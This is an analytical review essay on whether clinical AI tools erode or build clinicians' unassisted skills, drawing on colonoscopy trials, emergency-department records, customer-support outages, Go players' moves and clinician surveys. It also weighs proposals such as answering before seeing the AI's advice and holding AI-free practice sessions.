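The Polish and Japanese endoscopists were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) instead had 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics work without AI, then with it, then without it again. The endoscopists aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. Yuichi Mori was also one of the Polish study's researchers.

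The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp she judged to be 5 millimetres or larger. Norway's national register uses this measure because, unlike the ADR, it doesn't require a laboratory to confirm what the polyp was.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

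The inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps while they had AI, with odds 1.43 times as high as before (margin of error 1.11 to 1.84), but the experienced ones did not. After the AI was removed, neither group differed clearly from how it had started. Pedersen and colleagues report observing neither learning nor deskilling.

Most of the inexperienced group's apparent lasting improvement came from a change in who was doing the colonoscopies. Three of the seven endoscopists, all of whom had started with below-average detection rates, did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. The rate for the other four rose from 37.5% to 38.8%. After adjustment for differences between endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before AI (1.03 times as high, margin of error 0.79 to 1.34).

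That comparison may still miss a decline. In the last phase, the inexperienced group's patients were older than at the start, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease (15%, down from 26%). Both changes should have made polyps easier to find, and the figure of 1.03 isn't adjusted for them. These endoscopists had also gained about 17 months' experience between the first and last phases, so we might have expected them to improve anyway. Without a comparison group that never used AI, we can't tell whether using it held them back.

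For the experienced endoscopists, the odds after AI were 0.93 times those before (margin of error 0.76 to 1.12). That range is equivalent to anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The trial found no deskilling, but it can't rule out a decline nearly as large as the one in Poland.

### Training with AI in Kraków

Orzeszko and colleagues studied six trainees at one centre in Kraków. Three learned colonoscopy with AI and three without it, and each performed at least 500 colonoscopies under supervision. The researchers then examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each of them did without AI after qualifying.

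Clinicians who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. The reported difference was 5.3 points, with a margin of error from 2.9 to 7.6. The AI-trained group also found more serrated lesions (12.5% against 7.1%) and spent about a minute longer inspecting the colon as they withdrew the scope, although withdrawal times were missing for 38% of patients.

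Orzeszko and colleagues think the software's false alarms helped. A trainee who has to check every box on the screen may get into the habit of looking closely, and keep it when the boxes are gone. This would fit the experiments in which people learned more when they still had something to work out. Critics of the software expect the opposite, that trainees will wait for a box to appear instead of searching for themselves.

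However, the margin of error is much too narrow. It was calculated as if the study compared 6,000 patients, when the training differed between only six people. Endoscopists' rates vary a great deal, and Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' rates ranged from 14% to 36%. If endoscopists' rates typically lie about five points above or below the average, two groups of three would differ by at least 5.3 points about one time in five, even if AI in training made no difference. The researchers also didn't assign the trainees at random, and they had various mentors.

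### Why the results might differ

The table sets the four studies of unassisted work beside the Veterans study.

| Study | Who | Exposure to AI | Comparison | Outcome | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres; 1,443 colonoscopies | On some days, for about three months | Unassisted work before and after AI arrived | ADR | 28.4% to 22.4%, a fall of 6.0 points (1.6 to 10.5) | The patients may have changed |
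| Okumura and colleagues | 53 endoscopists at one Japanese hospital, no novices; 4,712 patients | In half the rooms, for three years | Unassisted work over time | Trend in ADR | No decline | Nobody worked without AI throughout |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics; 5,013 colonoscopies | One phase of about 100 colonoscopies or more | Unassisted work before AI and after its removal | Polyps of 5 mm or more | Odds 1.03 times as high for inexperienced (0.79 to 1.34), 0.93 for experienced (0.76 to 1.12) | Too small to rule out a moderate decline |
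| Orzeszko and colleagues | Six new endoscopists at one Polish centre; 6,000 colonoscopies | Throughout training | Training without AI | ADR | 35.5% against 30.3%, a difference of 5.3 points (2.9 to 7.6) | Three people in each group |
| Dominitz and colleagues | 816 endoscopists at 139 US facilities; about 334,000 colonoscopies | AI available at 42 facilities | Facilities without AI | ADR, with AI available | Up 4.2 points with AI, down 0.7 without | No test of unassisted work |

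Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains why they found no decline. The Polish endoscopists were switching between days with and without AI and may have kept relying on it out of habit, whereas the Norwegian endoscopists no longer had AI and may have lost the habit. This is plausible, but it can't explain the Japanese results, because those endoscopists were also switching. Perhaps a decline in the first three months disappears over three years.

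Experience may matter too. The Kraków trainees used the same software as the endoscopists in the other Polish study, so a difference between products can't explain why one group apparently improved and the other apparently got worse. Beginners have more to learn from the software and fewer good habits to lose. In Norway, it was the inexperienced endoscopists who found more polyps with AI, though they didn't keep the improvement. The Veterans study fits this pattern less well because endoscopists at every level benefited while they had the devices.

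The choice of measure could also hide or create a disagreement between the studies. The Norwegian researchers ignored polyps under 5 millimetres, which AI is best at finding. If endoscopists who get used to AI stop noticing small adenomas, the ADR would fall but the Norwegian measure might barely change. Missing small adenomas would also be less serious for patients than missing larger ones, because small adenomas seldom contain cancer.

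The Polish and Norwegian studies may disagree very little. Their margins of error overlap, and both results are compatible with a decline of two or three percentage points among experienced endoscopists. Both could also be compatible with no decline, if the end of screening in Poland changed who came for a colonoscopy. That seems at least as likely as that three months of part-time AI use reduced experts' detection rate by a fifth.

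### What a randomised study would need

A better study would randomly assign endoscopists, or whole centres, to work with or without AI for several months. Both groups would then work without AI for a while, seeing randomly assigned patients. Because the groups would work over the same period, a change in season or screening policy would affect both equally.

Budzyń and colleagues propose crossover trials, in which each endoscopist works both with and without AI, in random order. This design needs fewer people, but any lasting effect of the AI would carry over into a later period without it. Only the endoscopists who began without AI would show how people perform before exposure, so keeping two separate groups is safer.

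The number of endoscopists matters more than the number of patients. On the same assumption about how much endoscopists vary, a study would need about 20 endoscopists per group, each doing 100 unassisted colonoscopies, to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point decline. Detecting a three-point decline would take about four times as many endoscopists. A study of that size is feasible for a large health system. The Veterans study had 269 endoscopists at randomly chosen facilities with AI, and could have tested for deskilling by switching the devices off for a few weeks.

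The researchers should measure unassisted performance as soon as the AI is turned off and again some months later. A brief dip would suggest a lapse of attention, and a lasting one a loss of skill. Besides the adenoma detection rate (ADR), they should record withdrawal times and the number of serrated lesions and advanced adenomas found. Endoscopists will know whether the software is on, but the researchers don't have to tell them which weeks will be analyzed.

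## Long-run records and clinicians' own reports

The colonoscopy studies tested whether endoscopists found fewer adenomas when they worked without AI. Hospital records can also show whether a department keeps improving with experience after it starts using decision support. Sundaresan and Guler (2025) studied patient deaths in a sample of California emergency departments in *Algorithmic Recommendation Tools and Experiential Learning in Clinical Care*. They found that experience did less to reduce deaths once a department had adopted decision support.

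### Learning curves in emergency departments

A learning curve relates performance to cumulative experience, which for an emergency department could be the number of patients it has treated. Most curves are steep at first and then level off, because a department learns more from its hundredth patient than from its ten-thousandth. Researchers often assume that performance improves by a fixed amount each time experience doubles.

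In a hypothetical department that has treated 10,000 patients, 2.00% of patients die. Without decision support, mortality would fall by 0.10 percentage points with each doubling of experience. Decision support lowers mortality to 1.88% at once but flattens the curve, so each doubling then lowers it by only 0.04 points.

| Patients treated so far | Mortality without decision support | Mortality with it |
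|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.00% | 1.88% |
| 20,000 | 1.90% | 1.84% |
| 40,000 | 1.80% | 1.80% |
| 80,000 | 1.70% | 1.76% |

The department learns more slowly with decision support, but fewer of its patients die until it has treated 40,000 of them. So a flatter learning curve doesn't by itself mean that the software harmed anyone.

Sundaresan and Guler argue that decision support limits how much knowledge a department retains and retrieves. For example, a doctor who expects a prompt has less reason to remember what went wrong with a similar patient last year, and less practice at recalling it. They expected the curve to flatten more in departments with easier cases, because staff there would rely on the software more and lose more skill. They also expected more flattening where cases were much alike, because those departments have rigid routines that new software would disrupt. They report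 evidence that both the difficulty and variety of cases changed the effect.

But the curve could also flatten without any loss of skill. If the software immediately supplies what a department would have learned from its next 20,000 patients, those patients will bring less improvement. This would probably also happen most with easy, repetitive cases, because rules for them are easiest to write. The results on difficulty and variety therefore don't show which explanation is right. Taking the software away would help, but the departments had it when these deaths occurred, so the deaths reflect assisted performance.

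### How the comparison works, and what could go wrong

Sundaresan and Guler used a fixed-effects panel regression with a control function. A panel is a set of records that follows the same departments over time. Fixed effects give each department its own baseline, so the analysis compares a department with itself at other times. In a simplified form, the equation is

mortality = baseline + b × log(experience) + c × adopted + d × adopted × log(experience)

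The variable "adopted" is 0 before a department has decision support and 1 afterwards. The coefficient b is negative if experience reduces deaths, and d is positive if the curve is flatter after adoption. In the invented example, with logarithms to base 2, b is −0.10 and d is 0.06.

The baseline accounts for lasting differences between departments, such as one serving a poorer area than another, but it can't account for changes that happen around the time of adoption. For example, a new management team might buy the software and cut nursing staff in the same year.

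The control function is meant to deal with this problem. Researchers first predict which departments will adopt the software, and when. Whatever the prediction fails to explain may reflect hidden reasons for adopting, so they add it to the mortality equation to account for those reasons. To be convincing, the prediction needs to include something that affects adoption but has no other effect on deaths, which is hard to find and even harder to defend. Purchases by neighbouring hospitals might qualify, unless those hospitals compete for the same patients.

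Another difficulty is that the period with decision support always comes later, when a department has less left to learn. If real learning curves level off faster than the equation assumes, researchers will mistake the slowdown for an effect of the software. Comparison with departments that never adopt it helps guard against this, but only if both groups' curves would have had the same shape without the software.

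The systems may also have been very different from modern AI. Sundaresan and Guler submitted their article in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released, when decision support mostly meant alerts, reminders and standard sets of orders. A modern system can advise on many more cases, which might flatten the curve further, but it can also explain its advice, which might teach clinicians something. The study is a good reason to look for the same pattern with newer systems, but it can't show how large the effect would be.

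### Customer support agents when the AI fails

A study of customer support came closer to measuring what people had learned separately from the help they were getting. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a software company. Some got an AI assistant that read the chat and suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average.

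The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems per hour with the assistant, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before. New agents with the assistant were resolving 2.5 problems per hour after two months, a level that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoid calling this a learning curve because they can't tell whether the new agents were learning or just following suggestions.

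Software outages made it possible to check whether agents had learned from the assistant. These lasted from a few minutes to a few hours, and one happened because an engineer crashed the assistant with a load test. If agents had only been following suggestions, they should have slowed to their old pace during the outages.

Chats averaged 43 minutes before the assistant was introduced. Afterwards, they were 10% to 15% shorter when it was working and 15% to 25% shorter during outages. Agents who had used the assistant for only a month were little faster during an outage than they had been before they got it, but those who had used it for three months were clearly faster. We would expect this pattern if agents were gradually learning from the assistant.

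For outages, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could measure only how long a chat lasted, not whether the agent solved the problem. The estimates are also imprecise, and they show larger gains when the assistant was off than when it was on, which is odd. The researchers suggest that customers may have been asking different kinds of questions during outages.

Agents who had followed the suggestions closely in their first month got faster during outages, while those who had mostly ignored them did not. Perhaps agents had to try a suggestion and see how the customer reacted before they could learn from it. But agents chose how closely to follow the assistant, so those who followed it may simply have been keener to improve.

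Accountants in another study fared much worse than the support agents. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that they had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade, and that when they lost it they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. They had far longer to forget than the agents did, and the difference may also lie in how much work each system left to people. The agents still ran every conversation and used only 38% of the suggestions on average, while the accountants' software had taken over whole tasks.

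### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional players of the board game Go have learned from AI. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Programs stronger than any human became publicly available the next year, and professionals began to study with them. Players may not use these programs in matches, so their match records show how well they play without AI.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to compare the player's estimated chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's own choice. If the program's move would give a 52% chance and the player's gave 50%, the player's move scored 98 out of 100. Scores changed comparatively little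 for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory.

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) measures how much professional Go players improved, using games from 2015 to 2019. Before the AI programs were public, a professional's move reduced the chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Afterwards, this loss fell by about 0.76 points, or 30.5%. Younger players improved more than older ones.

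Memorising the program's moves can't explain all of the players' improvement. Shin and colleagues found that the roughly 60% of moves that differed from the program's choice had also improved. Moves after the twentieth had improved too, and by that point 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's preferred line.

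They also became better at trying something new. Before AlphaGo, a move that took the game into an unrecorded sequence scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, but afterwards the gap was only about 0.09 points.

Neither study had a comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, but the long flat period beforehand makes a coincidence unlikely. A more serious problem is that the players learned from AI and were also scored by AI. If the programs make the same mistakes, a player who copied those mistakes would appear to have improved. This is a small concern in Go, because the programs beat everyone, but it would be a large one in medicine, where a doctor who learned a system's errors would score well whenever the system's own answers were the standard.

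Learning from the same programs also made the players more alike. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied how professionals open play in each corner of the board. The four most popular patterns made up 8% to 13% of the total each year before the programs were available, and as much as 37% afterwards. The most popular new pattern had almost never appeared before. This is compatible with Shin and colleagues' finding that games became more original, because players can combine familiar corners in new ways across the whole board.

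The best players took up the new pattern most. Choi and colleagues suggest this is because the programs don't explain their moves, so only a very good player can work out why a move is strong and how to follow it up. However, in their study of move quality, weaker professionals improved more. Both could be true if the weaker players had more mistakes to remove.

### Why these experts get better feedback than doctors

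A Go player can review a game afterwards and see how good every move was, not just the moves that went badly, and how good the alternatives would have been. Doctors almost never learn how a different decision would have turned out, and neither did the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments.

Support agents usually see a customer's response to their reply within minutes, and often learn before the chat ends whether the problem has gone away, though they don't find out how the customer would have responded to a different reply. Their managers also review some of their conversations each week. An emergency doctor, by contrast, may send a patient home before the treatment has had time to work.

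Go players also face lower stakes than doctors, and can risk losing a practice game to test an idea. They study with the program but compete without it, so they regularly practice unassisted, which few hospitals arrange for their doctors. The Go results are therefore good evidence that experts can learn from AI, but weak evidence that doctors will learn from an AI that advises them during each decision.

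### What clinicians report about their own reliance

Records of deaths or chat times can't show why people changed how they worked. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, combined usage logs with interviews and group discussions at Penda Health in Kenya. They studied an early version of Penda's tool that gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. Penda later replaced the button, even though its use had risen from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months in 2024.

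Some clinicians at first feared that the tool would replace them, or doubted that it would add anything. Their confidence grew with training, support from colleagues and improvements to the tool. Clinicians rated only 31% of the tool's responses, and gave 99.5% of those a thumbs-up. They also described mistakes the tool made, such as classing a cough syrup as an antibiotic or recommending drugs that aren't available in Kenya.

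Eight of those interviewed said the tool helped them learn, but judging by the logs, most clinicians seem to have had other priorities. Penda offered a long form of advice that usually included a teaching point, and a short form that listed what to do. The long form fell from 16% of the visits with AI advice in February to 9% in September, when the short form accounted for 58%. Clinicians used the tool more over time, but their use of the form designed for teaching didn't grow as much. Busy clinicians have good reasons to prefer the short form.

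For *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 30 skin-cancer clinicians, mostly in Australia and New Zealand. Seven were melanographers, who photograph patients' skin and pick out suspicious spots for a dermatologist to examine. One said she relied on AI most when she started and less as she saw more skin, although she still relied on it. Three experienced melanographers had noticed new colleagues using it as a guide. Another asked, "Will I lose my clinical skills?" because she worried about what would happen if the AI went away.

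These accounts fit the idea that people need the AI less as they learn, but they are only a few people's impressions. Nobody followed trainees over time to see whether they came to rely on the AI less, or whether their own judgement had improved if they did.

Many of the experienced clinicians preferred to decide first, then use the AI as a check. They liked it when the AI agreed with them, and one dermatologist said it reassured her when she thought a spot was benign. She is least likely to discover a mistake in these cases, because she will usually leave a spot alone if she and the AI agree that it is harmless, and no laboratory result will then show whether they were both wrong. Her confidence in the AI and in herself could grow with every such agreement, whether or not it was correct.

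### A year of surveys with medical students

*AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the 12-month study that Ong and colleagues contrasted with the trial of misleading explanations. Yang's team surveyed the 372 students at the start of their placements, after six months and after a year. The students used AI for reading images and for decision support.

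Yang and colleagues analysed the answers with a cross-lagged panel model. It tests whether students who used AI more at one survey had higher critical-thinking scores at the next, after allowing for the scores they already had. It also tests whether better critical thinkers went on to use AI more. This improves on a single survey, which can't show which came first.

The heavier users reported greater gains in critical thinking and understanding of AI, but they may have been ambitious students who would have improved faster anyway. Students who feel good about their progress might also rate themselves highly on everything. A test of diagnosis without AI would have avoided the problem with self-ratings.

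Ong and colleagues report that AI literacy accounted for 38% of the link between using AI and critical thinking. They take this as a sign that supervision alone is not enough. That may be true, but all the students were supervised, so the study can't show how much difference supervision made.

### Fear of losing skills

Lenharo reports a US survey from June 2026 in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. These numbers probably come from a survey by Wolters Kluwer Health, which sells clinical decision support, because ThePrint gives them alongside figures on daily use that match that survey. The share of physicians using AI daily had risen from 10% to 38% in a year.

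How many clinicians report fearing deskilling depends on the question. Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use* reports that 74% of clinicians expected deskilling to be one of the greatest risks of relying too much on AI tools. A doctor could agree with that and still feel sure that her own skills were safe. Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients* notes that the survey's definition of deskilling also included a reduced ability to spot the AI's errors, which combines loss of skill with poor reliance on AI.

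EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* reports that in an American Medical Association survey earlier in the year, 88% of physicians were at least slightly concerned about loss of skill, and 70% were "very" or "somewhat" concerned about today's students and residents. It also reports that 76% thought AI improved their ability to care for patients. These findings are compatible, because a doctor can do better work with AI while becoming worse at working without it.

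None of these surveys tested clinicians' skills. Clinicians who work with AI every day have few chances to find out how well they perform without it, and some have probably read about the Polish colonoscopy study. Their fear is a good reason to measure their unassisted performance, but not a substitute for measuring it.

### Why more trust, or less, doesn't show better judgement

Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 patients, each of whom has one of two possible diagnoses. The AI is right in 60 cases and the doctor in the other 40. In her first month, she switches to the AI's answer for 40 patients. A year later, she switches in 60 of 100 similar disagreements. The table shows two ways this could turn out.

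| | Switches when the AI is right (60 patients) | Switches when the AI is wrong (40 patients) | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| After a year, if she has learned when to trust it | 50 | 10 | 80 |
| After a year, if she just trusts it more | 36 | 24 | 52 |

In both cases she would truthfully tell an interviewer that her trust had grown, and a log of her use would show the same increase. But she makes 20 more correct diagnoses than before in one case and eight fewer in the other. A fall in reliance is just as ambiguous, because the melanographer who came to rely on AI less might have been dropping only its bad advice, or its good advice as well.

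Something like this may have happened in customer support. The most skilled agents began following the AI's suggestions more often, and their adherence rose as quickly as everyone else's, even though the assistant slightly lowered the quality of their work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that these agents may have settled for adequate suggestions instead of writing better replies themselves.

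Clinicians may also use a tool less for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice. Duke Fuqua's *When Tech Tools Get Adopted or Ignored at Work* describes research on hospital tools for preventing readmissions. Readmissions are rare enough that staff may not notice when a tool works. Success can also make the problem seem less urgent, so people put less effort into using the tool.

### What linked records would add

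Penda's logs recorded whether someone used the AI at each visit, which kind of advice they chose and how they rated it. The logs that Obong'o and colleagues analysed identified the clinic but not the clinician, so they can't show whether individuals used the tool more or more people started using it. They also didn't record whether the clinician took the advice, or what happened to the patient.

To measure calibrated reliance, a hospital would need to record the clinician's own judgement before the advice appears, then the advice, the final decision and the outcome. It could then calculate how often she switches to good advice and to bad advice, and whether the difference grows over time. Asking for her judgement first might change how she uses the AI, but without that initial judgement, nobody can tell whether she followed the advice or already agreed with it.

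To limit verification bias, the hospital could follow up a random sample of the patients whom doctors chose not to test, or ask experts who haven't seen the AI's advice to review those patients' records.

Such a study would also need many patients. Suppose clinicians accept 30% of bad advice at first and 20% a year later. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, researchers would need about 290 cases of bad advice in each period. If clinicians and the AI disagree about one patient in ten, and the AI is wrong in four out of ten disagreements, finding 290 cases would take about 7,300 patients per period. One emergency doctor would take more than three years to see that many. Penda's clinics had about 258,000 visits in eight months, so a group of clinics could easily collect enough cases if it could find out the patients' outcomes.

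Linked records would still mostly measure how well clinicians perform with the system's help. But they would also show when the system was down, and decisions from those hours could give a first indication of how well clinicians work without it.

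## Proposals for keeping clinicians in practice, and their cost to patients

If linked records showed that clinicians were getting worse at working without AI, a hospital would have to decide how to respond. Most proposals keep the AI but have clinicians do some of the work themselves. This takes time and sometimes leads to a worse decision for the patient.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

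The simplest proposal is that clinicians form their own judgment before looking at the AI's answer. Nguyen's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* describes a trainee who sees a confusing case and asks an AI for the likely diagnoses before writing anything. Nguyen argues that trainees who always do this become good at editing the AI's answers but may never learn to work out a diagnosis from scratch.

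In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared giving physicians AI advice before and after they answered. The 70 US physicians, 39 of them residents, each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first, using conventional resources such as Google or a medical database, then saw the analysis and could revise. Both groups used a version of GPT-4 set up for the trial, which could compare its reasoning with the doctor's and point out disagreements.

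| Help available | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The second group scored 75% before seeing the AI and 82% after, but some of that gain may have come from taking another look at the case. The overall difference between seeing the AI first and answering first could easily be due to chance (margin of error −1.7 to 7.6 points). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI first did 8.9 points better (margin of error 1.1 to 16). Answering first may make some decisions worse, although this was one of several comparisons in a small trial.

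Answering first also took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half excluding six doctors who didn't follow the instructions. For a doctor who sees 20 patients in a shift, that would add 20 to 30 minutes.

Everett and colleagues measured only how accurate doctors were with the AI's help. They didn't test anyone alone afterwards, so the trial gives an idea of how much accuracy is lost when doctors answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, but not of whether they learn from doing so. Gajos and Mamykina's lay participants learned nothing extra from answering first.

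There is better evidence that answering first protects people from bad advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers were less easily misled if they had answered before seeing the AI's recommendation. It also warns that people may stick to a wrong first answer when the AI's advice is right.

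Doctors can also influence the AI. In a sample of 58 cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared on the AI's list in 48% of cases when the AI had seen them first, and in 3% when it had not. The researchers had instructed the AI to ignore the doctor's answers, but it didn't always do so. This makes the AI less useful as a second opinion. Developers could probably fix this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's answer, and still hiding the result from the doctor until she has recorded her own.

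Having doctors answer before they see the AI's output also gives a hospital a record of their own judgement, which it needs to measure calibrated reliance. Among doctors in the trial who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's output and fell in 12.

### Sessions without AI

Airlines have had to deal with pilots who rely too much on automation. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) describes the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 in San Francisco in 2013. The pilots had set the automatic throttle wrongly and trusted it to maintain their speed, until the aircraft was too slow to stay in the air. Pilots keep up their skills by flying manually on some routine flights, when the weather is good or they have little else to do.

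Ong and colleagues, who include eye doctors and airline safety staff, suggest that doctors should likewise handle a minimum number of cases without AI. The hospital could use the results as a benchmark for detecting any decline. They also suggest "surprise breaks", in which a hospital switches the AI off without warning to see how well staff cope.

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy is more cautious. Its official statement, *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, recommends that endoscopists learn the basics before using AI, and that hospitals monitor detection rates before, during and after introducing it. Hospitals might also need a period without AI to see how it has affected endoscopists' own ability, and could withdraw it if it has done harm. At least 90% of the experts who voted agreed with each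 recommendation, but they had no prospective studies to guide them. The statement makes no recommendation on whether trainees should start with AI or add it later.

Proposals in other specialties are similar and have just as little evidence behind them. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* recommends that people who perform ultrasound scans stay able to work unaided, but acknowledges no direct evidence of deskilling among them. In the survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, lung specialists from ten countries broadly supported measures to protect their skills, although most worked in places with little AI so far.

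Nobody seems to have tested whether AI-free sessions preserve skill. The Polish colonoscopy results are discouraging, because the endoscopists still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced. If AI caused their detection rate to fall, that much unaided practice didn't prevent the fall, and occasional sessions probably wouldn't either. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that switching back and forth encourages endoscopists to keep relying on the software. If so, a block of several weeks without AI might work better than scattered days.

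Simulated cases avoid the risk to patients. European rules require pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years, and Ong and colleagues propose similar sessions for doctors, using cases in which the AI fails. This would be easy to arrange for radiologists, who can practise on old scans, but harder for doctors who perform procedures.

### When AI-free sessions would pay for themselves

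We can use invented numbers to work out roughly when AI-free sessions would be worthwhile. Suppose AI raises an endoscopist's detection rate by 4 percentage points, and her hospital switches it off for 5% of her colonoscopies. Her average detection rate would fall by 5% of 4 points, or 0.2 points. In 1,000 colonoscopies, she would do 50 without AI, and in two of those patients she would find no growths when she would have found at least one with AI.

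Suppose also that this practice saves 6 points of unassisted skill. Whenever the AI is unavailable for some other reason, she then finds growths in six more patients per 100 than she would have if she had always used it. The practice breaks even when

6 × share of sessions in which AI is otherwise unavailable = 0.2

which gives a share of about 3.3%. In 1,000 colonoscopies, that is 33 sessions in which her better skill finds growths in two more patients, making up for the two she missed.

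A system that was down 3.3% of the time would be down for about 12 days a year, which is a lot for software that a hospital depends on. But a clinician might also work without AI because she had moved to a hospital that didn't have it, or because the software wasn't suitable for a particular patient.

So far the calculation assumes that her skill adds nothing while the AI is running. But an endoscopist who is used to searching for herself may notice growths that the AI misses. If practice raised her detection rate with AI by 0.21 percentage points, she would find growths in about one more patient in every 475. That gain would offset the harm practice does to patients, even if the AI never failed.

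The table shows how the break-even point changes with these assumptions. The last column adds a smaller benefit, 0.1 points, from catching the AI's errors.

| Unassisted skill saved | Break-even share of sessions without AI | Break-even share if she also catches some AI errors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| 3 points | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| 1 point | 20% | 12% |

The result depends most on how much skill the practice saves, which nobody knows. The fall in Poland was six points, but the Norwegian trial found no clear decline. If the practice saves no skill and the clinician catches no extra errors, the 0.2 points are lost for no benefit. Outages also provide practice, so planned sessions would add less where the AI often fails. A hospital that gives less weight to later patients would need a larger benefit, because the loss comes first.

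In an interview with UCSF CODEX, Siddique says that the best endoscopists gain least from AI, so their patients would lose least when they practice without it. But the Veterans study found no such difference in benefit.

### Questioning trainees about their use of AI

A supervisor can also make trainees reason for themselves without turning off the AI. Abdulnour and colleagues proposed a scheme for this in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2025, called DEFT-AI (diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and AI recommendation).

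Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a presentation for clinical teachers, sets out steps for teaching a trainee who has used a chatbot. Suppose the trainee has consulted it about a breathless patient and believes the problem is heart failure. The supervisor asks how the trainee reached that diagnosis and what she typed, to separate her thinking from the chatbot's output. The supervisor then asks for evidence for and against heart failure, and whether the trainee read the sources the chatbot cited. Next, the trainee explains where her reasoning differed from the chatbot's and which was right. The supervisor uses her answers to teach her about both medicine and AI, and finally advises her on using AI safely.

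*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes DEFT-AI as requiring trainees to state their own reasoning before they see the AI's recommendation, but in Ochsner's version the supervisor asks about prompts the trainee has already written. The timing could matter a great deal, because a trainee who has seen the answer may be able to give a convincing account of reasoning she never did.

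This proposal probably puts patients at the least risk, because the AI remains available and the supervisor may catch a mistake before it does harm. It takes up supervisors' time, but they could start immediately, without any change to the hospital's software. Ochsner also warns that if supervisors never use AI openly, residents will use it badly and in private.

Abdulnour and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers to clinical cases. That is a good reason to teach students to check a model's answers, but no trial seems to have tested whether this kind of questioning helps trainees do better alone. The scheme also needs supervisors who can diagnose well without AI, who may become harder to find, and it would not help doctors who no longer have a supervisor.

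### Support that adapts to the case

Greengrass proposes Bounded Reciprocal Adaptation for Clinician Engagement (BRACE), a system that adjusts how much work it leaves to the doctor. The adjustment depends mainly on the case, for example on whether the doctor seems confident although the evidence conflicts. It also depends on how she has handled similar cases recently and on her results in any optional practice cases she has done without AI.

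In Greengrass's imaginary example, a patient arrives at 2 a.m. with chest pain after a long flight. The system prompts the doctor to enter possible diagnoses, the findings she thinks matter most and how confident she is. It shows its own list only after she has answered, and then asks what finding would most change her mind. A scan rules out a blood clot in the lungs, and the patient goes home with a diagnosis of muscular pain.

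The patient returns 38 hours later, feeling worse. The next doctor can see from the saved reasoning that nobody has ruled out pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, which turns out to be the cause. A week later, the system offers the first doctor a private review, with the option of trying a similar case without AI.

BRACE changes when and how the system presents its advice, but not the advice itself. The doctor can ignore the opening questions and see the system's list straight away. This keeps the delay short, but a busy doctor might ignore the questions every time and get no practice.

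Nobody has tested BRACE, and Greengrass acknowledges that the questions, reviews and practice cases would all take time. Its central prediction is that doctors who do more of the reasoning while using AI will do better later without it. This will be hard to test because doctors get the most support on the hardest cases, so a doctor who had a lot of support might do worse afterwards only because her cases were harder.

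Greengrass also points out that doctors may want the most help with unfamiliar cases, which are the ones they could learn most from. A system that only gave more help with harder cases would take away the most valuable practice. BRACE is meant to avoid this by requiring the doctor to do more in such cases as well as giving her more information.

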